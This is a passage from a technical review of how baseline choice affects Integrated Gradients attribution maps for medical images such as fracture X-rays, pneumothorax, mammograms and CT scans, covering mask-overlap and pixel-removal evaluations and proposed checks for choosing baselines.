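The classifier's gradients therefore contribute a lot. On chest X-rays, they raise the share of attribution inside the mask from 3% to 12% by giving little weight to changes that don't affect the output. Manometry is an exception. The raw difference ranks the pixels there as well as IG does, so the generator alone seems to locate the finding, although the raw difference leaves more of its total outside the mask than IG does.

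The control also shows how imprecise the generators are. On chest X-rays, 97% of the total change lies outside the mask of the diseased region for both generators, because the mask is so small that many slight changes elsewhere add up. Per pixel, the generators still change the diseased region 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as the rest of the image, depending on the dataset and the model, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that the surrounding anatomy stays "largely intact".

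#### How realistic are the healthy versions?

To measure realism, Geiger and colleagues compared the generated images with real healthy images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how different two sets of images are in the features that a network extracts from them. They used the disease classifier as that network. For brain scans, the distance was 15.8 between two groups of real healthy images and 1,239.8 between healthy and diseased ones. The VAE's healthy versions were 291.1 from the real healthy images, so they closed about 78% of the gap.

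| Generator | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, share of gap closed | 45% | 17% | 35% |
| VAE, share of gap closed | 60% | 7% | 78% |
| Diffusion model, change per pixel inside the mask relative to outside | 3.15 | 2.07 | 5.37 |
| VAE, the same ratio | 3.21 | 1.70 | 3.55 |

On chest X-rays, most of the gap remains, and Geiger and colleagues report that their generators sometimes fail to produce realistic healthy versions of these images. That could explain why the benefit for pneumothorax is so small. If so, better generators should help. On each dataset, the generator that closed more of the gap also had the higher PR-AUC.

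The VAE's realism scores need some caution, however, because the classifier that produces them also guides the VAE's search. An image could score as healthier without looking healthier to a doctor.

#### The implanted tumours

The perfect counterfactual is known only for the artificial tumours. Geiger and colleagues implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half of their healthy brain scans and trained a new classifier to detect it. Mask overlap got gradually worse as they moved the baseline in steps from the original scan, through their generated versions, to black.

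Part of this result follows from the arithmetic, because when the original scan is the baseline, all attribution must fall inside the mask whatever the classifier uses. The gradual decline in overlap is informative, since overlap could have collapsed as soon as the baseline became imperfect. In a second test, the researchers added more and more noise to the counterfactuals for real patients, and overlap also declined gradually on all three datasets.

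The implants could also provide a cleaner test of black baselines. One could insert the same shape first as a bright object and then as a dark one, retrain the classifier each time, and compare black and white baselines. The published paper used one kind of implant and did not report how its brightness affected the maps.

### Fracture X-rays

The most relevant numbers for fractures come from an April 2025 study by Najafi and colleagues, which tested whether adversarially robust networks, which resist tiny deliberate changes to an image, produce maps that match surgeons' judgments more closely. The researchers retrained only the last layer of six networks pretrained on photographs to detect fractures. Under attack, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 0% for the only standard network and from 99.2% to 87.0% for the most robust network, MeanSparse.

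The table shows the percentage of the points the surgeons marked on 69 fracture X-rays that fall within the top 5% of pixels in each map. A random map would cover about 5% of the points.

| Network | IG | DeepLIFT, zero baseline | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 29.1 | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| Swin | 23.2 | 12.2 | 26.0 |
| NIG | 20.6 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| Revisiting | 26.3 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Light | 9.8 | 8.9 | 17.5 |
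| Standard | 3.6 | Not reported | 10.4 |

For the standard network, IG did no better than chance, and it was slightly below chance in the top 15%, 25% and 85% of pixels. Plain gradients, which aren't multiplied by the difference between the image and the baseline, were above chance at all four cutoffs. A baseline that gives dark fracture lines almost no attribution would produce this pattern. The pattern would be stronger if the maps kept their signs, because nearly black pixels would then rank at the bottom. The paper doesn't explain how negative IG scores were treated.

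But the other rows make a strong baseline effect less likely. All six networks were given the same fractures, so an unsuitable baseline should have lowered IG's coverage in every row. IG and plain gradients are practically equal for NIG and differ by 2.6 percentage points for MeanSparse. DeepLIFT, whose baseline was certainly all zeros, has the same coverage as plain gradients for MeanSparse. Changing the network raised IG's coverage from 3.6% to 29.1%, far more than any gap between methods within a row.

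Najafi and colleagues don't give enough detail to settle the matter. They leave open whether IG's baseline was zero or mean-based, and they normalised the images without saying how, so even a zero baseline may have been grey. They attribute the differences between networks to robustness and do not discuss the baseline as a cause. Their results are compatible with some loss of credit for dark pixels, but they did not test for it.

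A few searches of PubMed and preprint servers in December 2026 found no study that changes only the baseline on fracture images. One reason may be that fracture researchers often use Grad-CAM, which needs no baseline. *Invisible Yet Detected* (2025), on pelvic fractures, uses Grad-CAM to illustrate correct and incorrect predictions. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a model that drafts reports on bone X-rays, uses it for heatmaps that doctors can switch on while reading. For some of its illustrations, *MSK-LLaVA* subtracts the score for "no fracture" from the score for the fracture finding. This puts the contrast with a healthy patient in the output being explained, whereas a baseline would put it in the image. There is no such test for melanoma either, because Margeloiu and colleagues compared only two kinds of random noise.

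The nearest equivalent is from civil engineering. In *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI*, Forest, Porta and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise cracks in stone walls and used attribution maps to outline them. With the usual zero baseline, which they describe as black, the attributions "tend to be spread over large areas surrounding the crack". This resembles the three-pixel example, where the bone on either side receives the attribution that belongs to the fracture.

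Replacing the black image with the average of several undamaged wall images, while keeping the same network, raised IG's F1 score from 11.1% to 18.9%. This score measures the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the true crack. Most of the map was still wrong, whereas a network trained on hand-drawn crack outlines reached an F1 score of 83.7%.

It's uncertain how far this applies to bone, since many fracture lines on X-rays are grey and a black baseline may do less harm there. The undamaged wall images also aren't aligned with each other, so their average is probably close to a uniform stone colour. Forest and colleagues' result may therefore show only that a medium shade is a better baseline than black for dark cracks, not that the baseline has to be free of damage.

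### Adding white to black on CT scans

An older experiment did change only the baseline on medical images, though the network was not detecting a disease. In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell whether a patient had received a contrast agent before a chest CT scan. The agent brightens blood vessels. The task is easy, and the network reached 99.4% accuracy on 4,144 slices from 259 patients. The researchers chose this task because experts know where to look, and a clinical expert helped them draw masks around the relevant anatomy in 290 slices.

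They compared IG with a black baseline to the average of IG with black and white baselines. To measure fidelity, they replaced pixels in order of importance and recorded how much faster the network's accuracy fell when they started with the most important pixels than when they started with the least important. AUC and Dice both measure mask overlap, but AUC does so pixel by pixel and Dice does so after the pixels are grouped into regions.

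| Measure | Plain gradient | IG, black | IG, black and white | EG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity × 10, absolute scores | 4.9 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| AUC, absolute scores | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Dice, absolute scores | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Fidelity × 10, signed scores | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| AUC, signed scores | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Dice, signed scores | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

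With absolute scores, adding a white baseline to the black one raised the fidelity of IG by more than a third but left its mask overlap almost unchanged. The overlap alone would have given the impression that the baseline doesn't matter. However, the fidelity test may have favoured the combined baseline because it replaced pixels with the same two colours, black in slices with contrast agent and white in slices without it.

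The signed scores were so poor that Brocki and colleagues recommend checking for each model whether absolute values work better. They suggest that attribution methods may be bad at predicting signs in complex networks, but the baseline could also explain the poor scores. In a slice without contrast agent, the vessels are grey, and their lack of brightness is the evidence. Grey is still brighter than black, so with a black baseline these pixels count against the correct answer, just as nearly black fracture pixels do. EG compares the same vessels with other patients' images, some of which have bright vessels, so the sign can be correct. Its signed fidelity was 3.6, against 0.0 for a black baseline. Separate results for slices with and without the agent would show whether this explanation is correct, but the paper does not report them.

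### Dense breasts and a black baseline

The problem is partly reversed in mammograms, where dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, asked whether attribution maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The November 2026 study covers 1,345 images of breasts with cancer from 751 patients and uses three types of network. All of its IG maps start from a black image.

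The main measure is the ratio of the average attribution per pixel in the lesion to that in the rest of the breast. For IG, this ratio was about 35% lower in dense breasts (0.62 bits on a log2 scale). The highest point of the map also fell inside the lesion less often, by 10.4 percentage points.

A black baseline could produce such a gap even if the network treated all breasts alike. Suppose a lesion has brightness 0.9, dense tissue 0.7 and fatty tissue 0.3, and all gradients are equal. The lesion then gets 3 times as much attribution per pixel as fatty tissue (1.58 bits) but only 1.29 times as much as dense tissue (0.36 bits). The resulting gap of 1.2 bits is twice the one Jaheen measured and comes entirely from the difference factor.

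Several of the study's controls suggest that this isn't the main cause. Replacing a network's learned weights with random ones leaves the difference factors unchanged, so a gap due to brightness alone should persist, but the density gap disappeared in the one network where Jaheen tried this with IG. Two methods without a black baseline, Grad-CAM and occlusion with a blurred patch, also had larger gaps than IG (0.86 and 1.27 bits).

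Most of IG's gap seems to come from the type of cancer. In this dataset, 59% of the cancers in dense breasts were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in non-dense breasts. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. Adjusting for cancer type and other differences between the cases gave IG a gap of +0.10 bits (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.35). An exploratory analysis that adjusted each method separately gave −0.19 bits (−0.39 to 0.02). Neither analysis adjusted for the brightness of the surrounding tissue, so a strong effect of the baseline should still have been visible.

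The black baseline may still have a small effect. The networks also relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, which would lower a faithful map's scores with any baseline. Separating the two effects would require repeating the IG maps with a different baseline. The study also can't show how a black baseline affects attribution for dark findings, because its lesions are mostly bright.

### What mask overlap cannot show

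Nearly all these comparisons depend on expert masks. Geiger and colleagues used them because they found pixel-removal tests unsuitable for their images. But an attribution map can miss the mask either because the method failed or because the network used other parts of the image. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) found that seven attribution methods, including IG, located findings on chest X-rays significantly worse than radiologists did. They acknowledged that it is difficult to know whether the model or the attribution method caused the errors.

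Networks do use evidence outside the expected region. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a public collection of chest X-rays and then hid parts of the test images. For all five diagnoses studied, including pneumothorax, networks trained on full images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Performance rose when the visible region was a box around the lungs, so part of the reason may be that some evidence lies just outside the lung outline. But networks trained and tested on images with that box removed still reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 for fluid around the lungs. A faithful attribution map of such a network would overlap poorly with a mask of the expected region.

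This isn't true of every network. In the same study, networks that detect glaucoma from retinal photographs performed close to chance without the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) reports similar performance with and without chest tubes for a method that outlines the lungs before classifying them. How much attribution should fall inside a mask therefore depends on the network and has to be measured separately.

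High overlap can also be misleading, particularly with counterfactual baselines. In the earlier example of a network that uses both the air of a pneumothorax and a chest drain, a baseline that lacks both puts 44% of the attribution outside a mask of the air. If the generator leaves the drain in place, the overlap is perfect, but only because the drain gets no attribution, even though the network uses it as a shortcut. Some of the advantage Geiger and colleagues measured could arise this way.

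Brocki and colleagues' results show that overlap and fidelity can rank methods very differently. With absolute scores, the two versions of IG had the best Dice scores of the seven methods, but IG with a black baseline had the lowest fidelity. The researchers suggest that the network may use only a few of the pixels in the mask, or features outside it.

Scores also depend on how experts draw the masks. In the mammography data, the outline of a calcification encloses the whole cluster, including the normal tissue between the specks. A perfect map of the specks would leave much of the mask blank, which may contribute to the low scores for calcifications. Experts can't draw a mask for a fracture they can't see, yet the network in *Invisible Yet Detected*, trained only on visible pelvic fractures, classified a test set of hard-to-see ones with 82% accuracy.

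Because exact outlines are such a strict standard, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial radiology model, calls overlap measures "the wrong yardstick" for its maps. The report counts a hit when the region the model attends to falls inside a box around the fracture. This is reasonable if the aim is to direct a doctor to the right place, but it cannot detect when a black baseline fails on a thin fracture, because the box also contains the bone on both sides. In the three-pixel example, the black baseline's scores of (0.4, 0, 0.4) would count as a hit, although the fracture itself scores zero.

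## Why can pixel-removal tests miss the failure?

Unlike mask overlap, pixel-removal tests check whether the network uses the highlighted pixels. They replace the highest-scoring pixels with a chosen value and measure how the network's output changes. If that value is black, replacing a black fracture line changes nothing, so a map that leaves the fracture blank can perform better than one that highlights it.

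### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) proposed two tests that are still in common use, deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution score, highest first.
2. Replace the first few per cent with a chosen value and run the network on the altered image.
3. Repeat with the next few per cent until none of the original pixels remain.
4. Plot the output against the fraction replaced and measure the area under the curve.

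If the map ranks the pixels well, the output falls quickly and the area is small. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the patient's pixels, highest-scoring first. A good map makes the output rise quickly in this test, so a large area is better.

Researchers don't agree on what should replace removed pixels. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the original deletion test sets pixels to zero, while the original insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average colour of the training images for both tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean and blurred replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement because the scores are sensitive to which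 one is used.

### The replacement value is a second baseline

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) calls the source of the replacement values a "baseline reference image". Each pixel in an altered image comes from either the patient's image $x$ or this reference image $r$. If $x_i = r_i$, replacing pixel $i$ doesn't change its value, so it can't affect the output. Likewise, IG gives zero attribution to a pixel whose value matches the IG baseline.

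The three-pixel detector $F$ outputs 0.8 on the fractured bone (0.8, 0, 0.8). Replacing the middle pixel with 0 leaves the output at 0.8, while replacing it with 0.8 lowers the output to 0. The table shows the full deletion test for two maps. The test removes the bone first when it follows the black-baseline map, (0.4, 0, 0.4), and the fracture first when it follows the intact-bone map, (0, 0.8, 0).

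| Replacement value | Outputs, black-baseline map | Area | Outputs, intact-bone map | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.27 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.53 |
| Grey (0.45) | 0.8, 0.63, 0.45, 0 | 0.49 | 0.8, 0.35, 0.18, 0 | 0.31 |
| Bone (0.8) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 |

In the deletion test, the black-baseline map, which leaves the fracture blank, scores much better than the other map when removed pixels are replaced with black, but worse when they are replaced with grey or bone values. Insertion from a black image has the same fault, because the fracture pixel already has its final value at the start. The area under the insertion curve is 0.53 for the black-baseline map and 0.27 for the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion because insertion starts from an arbitrary black image that is far from the input, but for a black fracture,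 deletion with black is no better.

Black replacement also can't distinguish $F$ from $H$, the useless detector that responds only to bright bone. The two give the same output on every image whose middle pixel is black, so their deletion curves are identical for any ranking.

If the fracture pixel is nearly black, replacing it with black seems to confirm the reversed sign. When the pixel's value is 0.1, the output is 0.7, and painting the pixel black raises the output to 0.8. This matches the score of −0.1 that IG gives the pixel with a black baseline. Because the test and the map both use black as the reference, a good result in the test is not independent evidence for the map.

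### Replacements that change the diagnosis

Replacing pixels can also create false evidence. Painting the middle pixel of intact bone black raises $F$'s output from 0 to 0.8. On a full X-ray, black patches on bright bone might look like new fractures and keep the output high after the test has removed the real one. The patches might also differ from anything in the training data, and the output could then change for reasons unrelated to the fracture.

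In *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging, a network seems to treat the replacement value as a sign of disease. The tutorial trains this small network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and runs deletion tests that replace pixels with 0, which is mid-grey because pixel values run from −1 to 1. On one X-ray with pneumonia, the deletion area was 0.998 for plain gradients, 0.997 for Grad-CAM and 0.990 for IG. Areas this close to 1 are possible only if the network still gave a high probability of pneumonia when almost every pixel was grey.

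Pneumonia makes parts of the lung paler, so grey on dark lung may look like pneumonia. The training set also had nearly three times as many pneumonia images as normal ones, so the network may favour the more common class. Either way, these curves are weak evidence about the maps. Occlusion did much better, at 0.592, but it computes its scores by covering patches with the same grey that the test uses.

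Jain, Salman and colleagues studied such distortions systematically in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and observed how the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, changed. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which treats an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out.

As more patches turned black, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the photograph. When patches were left out instead of blacked out, the transformer tended to keep its prediction or switch to a related class. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

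The bias made removal tests almost useless for comparing maps of ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, a method that switches off random combinations of patches and estimates how much each patch matters. Removing the top-ranked patches changed ResNet-50's predictions about equally fast whether the ranking came from its own map, came from another network's map or was random. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when the ranking came from its own map, as they should in a working test.

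Replacing pixels with average or random colours caused similar problems. Blurring caused less bias, but it leaves information behind, because Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs they had blurred completely.

Missingness bias also affects medical networks, including transformers when input patches are blacked out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain MRI scan in which a transformer correctly detects a tumour. When black patches cover irrelevant areas, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across the dataset, the shift towards "healthy" persisted even when the researchers left the central patches, where a tumour was most likely, uncovered. If covering almost any part of a scan lowers the tumour score, the pixels highlighted by even a poor map can appear important.

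Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a linear adjustment of the network's outputs, trained so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. This takes much less computation than retraining the network. But it can't reveal the role of a black finding, because placing a black patch over black pixels doesn't change the network's output, so the adjustment has no difference to correct. They note that some patches in their MRI scans were already black before masking.

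*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much the replacement for removed pixels can matter. The study used deletion tests on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The tests replaced patches with a "black" far darker than any pixel in the test scans, each scan's own darkest value, or an extreme white. They also used attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the removed patches.

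| Replacement | Random ranking | Range across attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.346 to 0.358 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 to 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 to 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 to 0.417 |

Lower values are better. When pixels were replaced with extreme black, the attribution methods were practically indistinguishable from a random ranking, probably because the altered scans were so unlike real ones. With the other replacements, every method beat the random ranking. The scan's own darkest value worked fairly well, so realistic black doesn't always ruin the test. But the study did not include IG or report dark findings separately, and the network was right only 57% of the time.

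### Retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels probably contained information that the original network could use.

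"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR (remove and retrain) to three photograph datasets, replacing 10% to 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. The original ImageNet network was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the initial drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from lost information.

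IG with a black baseline did worse than a random ranking on all three collections. Plain gradients, which use no baseline, also did worse than random, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation. Squaring the scores before ranking the pixels made both methods slightly better than random. Squaring changes the ranking only by moving up pixels with strongly negative scores, so part of the problem was the sign of the scores.

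One weakness of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the map. The retrained network can also switch to other evidence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network that uses only one of two closely related features. A correct map highlights that feature, but after it is removed, a retrained network can stay accurate by using the other, so the map looks wrong. For a pneumothorax, the second feature could be a chest drain.

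The positions of the replaced pixels can also reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that a retrained network can use them as a cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested this by training a network on the masks alone, without the images. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images. In a fracture image, a map that traces the line perfectly would leave a fracture-shaped mark in the average colour. A retrained network could learn to recognise that mark, and the perfect map would then fail the test.

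The 2022 paper's own method, ROAD, makes the mask harder to detect by filling removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that another successor, Eval-X, trains a single substitute network on images with half of the pixels masked at random. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, and the retrained network's own LIME map then did better than the others. But none of this retraining helps if the replacement has the same colour as the finding. Even if a network has been trained on black patches, blacking out a black fracture line leaves the line in the image.

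### A map restricted to the expert's mask

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger and colleagues checked whether removal tests suit medical images. They took the maps made with a zero baseline and set every score outside the expert's mask to zero, so these reference maps assigned no importance to healthy tissue. If a removal test rewards maps for finding the disease, the reference maps should score very well.

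The researchers used two tests. One replaced the highest-scoring pixels, and the other replaced increasingly large squares around the map's centre of mass. Each test used three replacement values: the image's average, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of all healthy training images at each position. The reference map was not consistently among the best, particularly when the test replaced the highest-scoring pixels. The results also varied with the replacement value, and the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing one.

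Geiger and colleagues give two possible explanations. The network may use evidence outside the mask, such as a chest drain, in which case the test correctly penalises a map that omits it. Or the disturbance from replacing the pixels may affect the network more than the loss of the information they contained. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The reference map may be another reason. It contains no false credit, but it can leave out credit that diseased areas should get. On chest X-rays, the zero baseline is black, so the darkest air in a pneumothorax tends to get the weakest scores within the mask. The mask is also small, and every pixel outside it scores zero, so once the test has replaced the pixels inside the mask, it replaces the rest in an arbitrary order. This explanation works less well for the brain scans, where the tumours are mostly bright.

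### Which removal tests work for dark findings?

The most informative test for a dark finding is to fill it with plausible healthy tissue. In the three-pixel example, replacing the fracture with bone lowers the output of $F$ from 0.8 to 0 but leaves the output of $H$ at 0.8. This shows, without using a map, whether the network responds to the fracture. If the output falls but the map left the fracture blank, the map is misleading.

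The method for filling in removed pixels has to suit the finding. Estimating them from their neighbours works for a thin fracture, because the neighbours are bone. In a pneumothorax with a wide pocket of air, a test that replaces a few pixels at a time would fill them with more air. Replacing the whole pocket at once avoids this but produces a smooth area without the fine vessels of a healthy lung. An average of healthy scans also blurs these vessels, so a pneumothorax probably needs a generative model. For simpler tasks, a plain colour may be enough, as in the CT study that chose black or white depending on the slice's label.

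For a fall in the output to be evidence that the network used the finding, the fill must remove nothing else the network relies on. A generator that erases a chest drain along with the air would make the air look more important than it is. The fill must also look natural enough not to affect the output itself. Filling a healthy area of the same size in the same way is a partial check, since the output should barely change.

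If removing a finding doesn't lower the output, the network may still have used it. Suppose the network outputs 1 whenever it detects either air or a drain. Filling in the air then doesn't change the output as long as the drain is visible, even though the air alone would have been enough for the diagnosis.

Healthy fill is less suitable for ranking baselines because it favours maps whose baseline resembles the fill, just as black replacement favours maps with a black baseline. If the same generator produces both the counterfactual baseline and the replacement pixels, an error in the generator can raise the map's score instead of exposing the problem.

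A vision transformer can be tested by leaving out patches instead of recolouring them, which can remove a black finding as easily as a bright one. This assumes that the network works well on incomplete images, and a 16 by 16 pixel patch usually contains bone as well as the fracture line. Leaving out a patch also doesn't replace the finding with healthy tissue. If a network detects a pneumothorax by the absence of vessels, the vessels are still absent when the dark area is left out, so the output may stay high.

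## How should a baseline be chosen and checked for a given diagnosis?

A baseline should show what a doctor would expect to see if the finding were absent, and it should differ from the patient's image at the pixels that carry the finding. Choosing one takes four steps:

1. State the clinical contrast in words, such as "fracture rather than intact bone".
2. Find out which pixel values carry the finding, using the numbers that enter the network.
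3. Choose a baseline that shows the alternative and differs from the finding at those pixels. For a dark finding it should be brighter than the finding, because a darker baseline reverses the sign of the score.
4. Check the baseline before interpreting any map.

The first step follows Merrick and Taly's advice to choose references that fit the question. The third step is close to semantic missingness, which Geiger and colleagues define in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. The second step and the rule about brightness are inferences from the IG formula. The procedure as a whole is untested.

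### Five quick checks

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the input values for black and white | A zero baseline that isn't black, inverted images | Whether black suits the diagnosis | Inferred |
| Run the model on the baseline | A baseline that looks diseased to the model | A black baseline that scores near zero | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Compare the lesion's pixels with the baseline | Pixels that must score zero or may get the wrong sign | Whether the model uses those pixels | Inferred |
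| Compare maps from black and white baselines | Scores that depend on the baseline's colour | Which map answers the doctor's question | Inferred, though *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* advises testing several baselines for DeepLIFT |
| Add up the scores | Too few integration steps | Any unsuitable baseline | Sundararajan and colleagues |

#### Printing black and white

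The preprocessing in *MSK-LLaVA*, the fracture-reading system, shows the need for the first check, which takes one line of code. The software scales brightness to between 0 and 65,535, subtracts 16,250.71 and divides by 17,877.68. Black therefore enters the network as −0.91 and white as 2.76, while zero is a dark grey at about 25% of full brightness. The system doesn't use IG, but IG with an all-zero baseline would give no credit to fracture pixels of that grey. It could instead credit the black padding around the X-ray, which differs from the baseline.

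Printing white as well can reveal a wrong bit depth. For 8-bit images, the developers divide both constants by 256. Without this division, white would come out as −0.89, almost the same as black. Printing the values of two pixels from a real image, one of air beside the patient and one of dense bone, also helps. If air has the higher value, the image is inverted.

#### Running the model on the baseline

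For the contrast "fracture rather than intact bone", the fracture score on the baseline should be about as low as on real X-rays of intact bone. A higher score suggests that the baseline still contains something the model treats as evidence of a fracture, like the hospital marker that kept the output at 0.4 in an earlier example. A low score is only weak evidence that the baseline is suitable, since an unsuitable black baseline can also score low.

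#### Comparing the lesion with the baseline

The third check needs an expert's outline of the finding but no gradients. If $M$ is the set of pixels inside the outline, the share that nearly matches the baseline is

$$s = \frac{\text{number of pixels in } M \text{ with } |x_i - x'_i| < \tau}{\text{number of pixels in } M} ,$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance, such as 5% of the range from black to white. The share on the wrong side of the baseline matters too. For a dark finding, these are the pixels brighter than the baseline by more than the tolerance.

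Suppose a fracture outline contains 200 pixels, of which 120 are black and 80 are grey at 0.25:

| Baseline | Nearly match | Wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 60% | 40% |
| Dark grey (0.25) | 40% | 0% |
| Intact bone (0.8) | 0% | 0% |

With a black baseline, no pixel in this fracture can get a positive score if the network responds to darkness. Both shares depend on how tightly the expert drew the outline, and they mean little for a finding that consists of missing texture.

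#### Comparing two opposed baselines

If a pixel of brightness $x$ has the same average gradient $g$ on the paths from black and from white, its scores are $xg$ and $(x-1)g$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $g$, whatever the pixel's brightness. A pixel that scores near zero in both maps therefore probably has little influence on either path, while one that scores near zero in only one map does so because its brightness is close to that map's baseline.

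Adding a white baseline can separate two detectors that a black baseline cannot. On the fractured bone (0.8, 0, 0.8), the detector $F$, which uses the fracture, and the useless detector $H$ both get attributions of (0.4, 0, 0.4) from black. From white, $F$ gets (−0.1, 1.0, −0.1) and $H$ gets (−0.1, 0, −0.1). In $F$, a grey fracture of 0.45 gets −0.45 from black and +0.55 from white. When the sign changes like this, neither map should be interpreted alone. It's best to show the two maps side by side, because averaging them hides the change.

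In a deep network the gradients usually differ between the two paths, so the subtraction is only approximate. Both paths also start from implausible images and may share errors.

#### Adding up the scores

The software should add up the signed scores before it clips them or takes absolute values. Even if the total is right, errors at individual pixels may have cancelled out. Comparing the map pixel by pixel with one calculated in more steps can expose these errors. Sarpong and Commey include this stricter test in a worked example, where a 200-step calculation differs by less than 1% from a 2,000-step reference.

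### A fracture line

Without the fracture, the image would show the same bone with no fracture line. That line is darker than the bone beside it but often grey, so both black and mid-grey baselines are risky. The choice of baseline depends on whether the user already knows where the fracture is.

If a radiologist has marked the line and the question is whether the network uses it, the simplest baseline replaces the line's pixels with values from the bone on either side. Only those pixels can then receive nonzero scores, so the map lies inside the mark whatever the network does, and it isn't evidence that the network uses the right region. The useful result is the fall in the network's output from the X-ray to the baseline, which equals the sum of the scores.

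An attribution map can show which parts of an X-ray the network uses only if the baseline differs from the X-ray in more than the marked line. A blurred copy is the easiest option. In the middle of a bone, a blur with a standard deviation of 20 pixels almost removes a line three pixels wide. The blur works less well at the edge of the bone, where cracks in the outer layer appear. If bone has a value of 0.8 and soft tissue 0.3, the blurred value at the edge is about 0.55. Intact bone there differs from the baseline by 0.25 and can receive attribution, while a faint fracture with a value of 0.60 is brighter than the baseline, so its difference from the baseline has the wrong sign.

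A narrower blur affects a thinner strip along the edge but leaves more of the fracture in the baseline. With a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the baseline at the centre of a black line is about 0.61 instead of 0.75. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, might be better because it can remove a line that covers less than half of the neighbourhood while keeping most edges sharp. This suggestion is based on how the filter works, not on an experiment.

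These choices are all inferred. The closest measured support comes from the study of cracks in stone walls, where an average image of undamaged walls gave better attribution maps than a zero baseline. Some fractures appear as bright bands where fragments overlap, and a baseline chosen for dark lines may suit them poorly. It therefore makes sense to sort the test images by appearance before choosing a baseline.

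### A pneumothorax

For pneumothorax, the healthy alternative is lung that reaches the chest wall. No single shade can represent it, because the escaped air may be only slightly darker than healthy lung and its lack of vessels is part of the evidence. The best baseline for this comparison is a generated healthy version of the same X-ray.

The measured benefit was small, and most of the attribution still fell outside the expert's mask. Users should therefore expect a rough map even with the most suitable baseline.

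The generator needs its own check, such as the ratio of the change per pixel inside the mask to the change per pixel outside it. A ratio near 1 would mean the generator alters the diseased area no more than the rest of the image. Geiger and colleagues' generators came closest to 1 on chest X-rays, but they set no minimum acceptable ratio.

A realism score can't replace this check. In five of the six combinations of dataset and generator, healthy versions that more closely resembled real healthy images tended to give maps with less attribution outside the mask. The exception was the case that matters here, the diffusion model on chest X-rays.

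The main remaining risk is that the model uses a chest drain as a shortcut. If a drain is visible, a second baseline should keep the air and remove the drain, so that the map can show whether the model relies on it. This advice is an inference from the formula.

### A contrast-enhanced brain tumour

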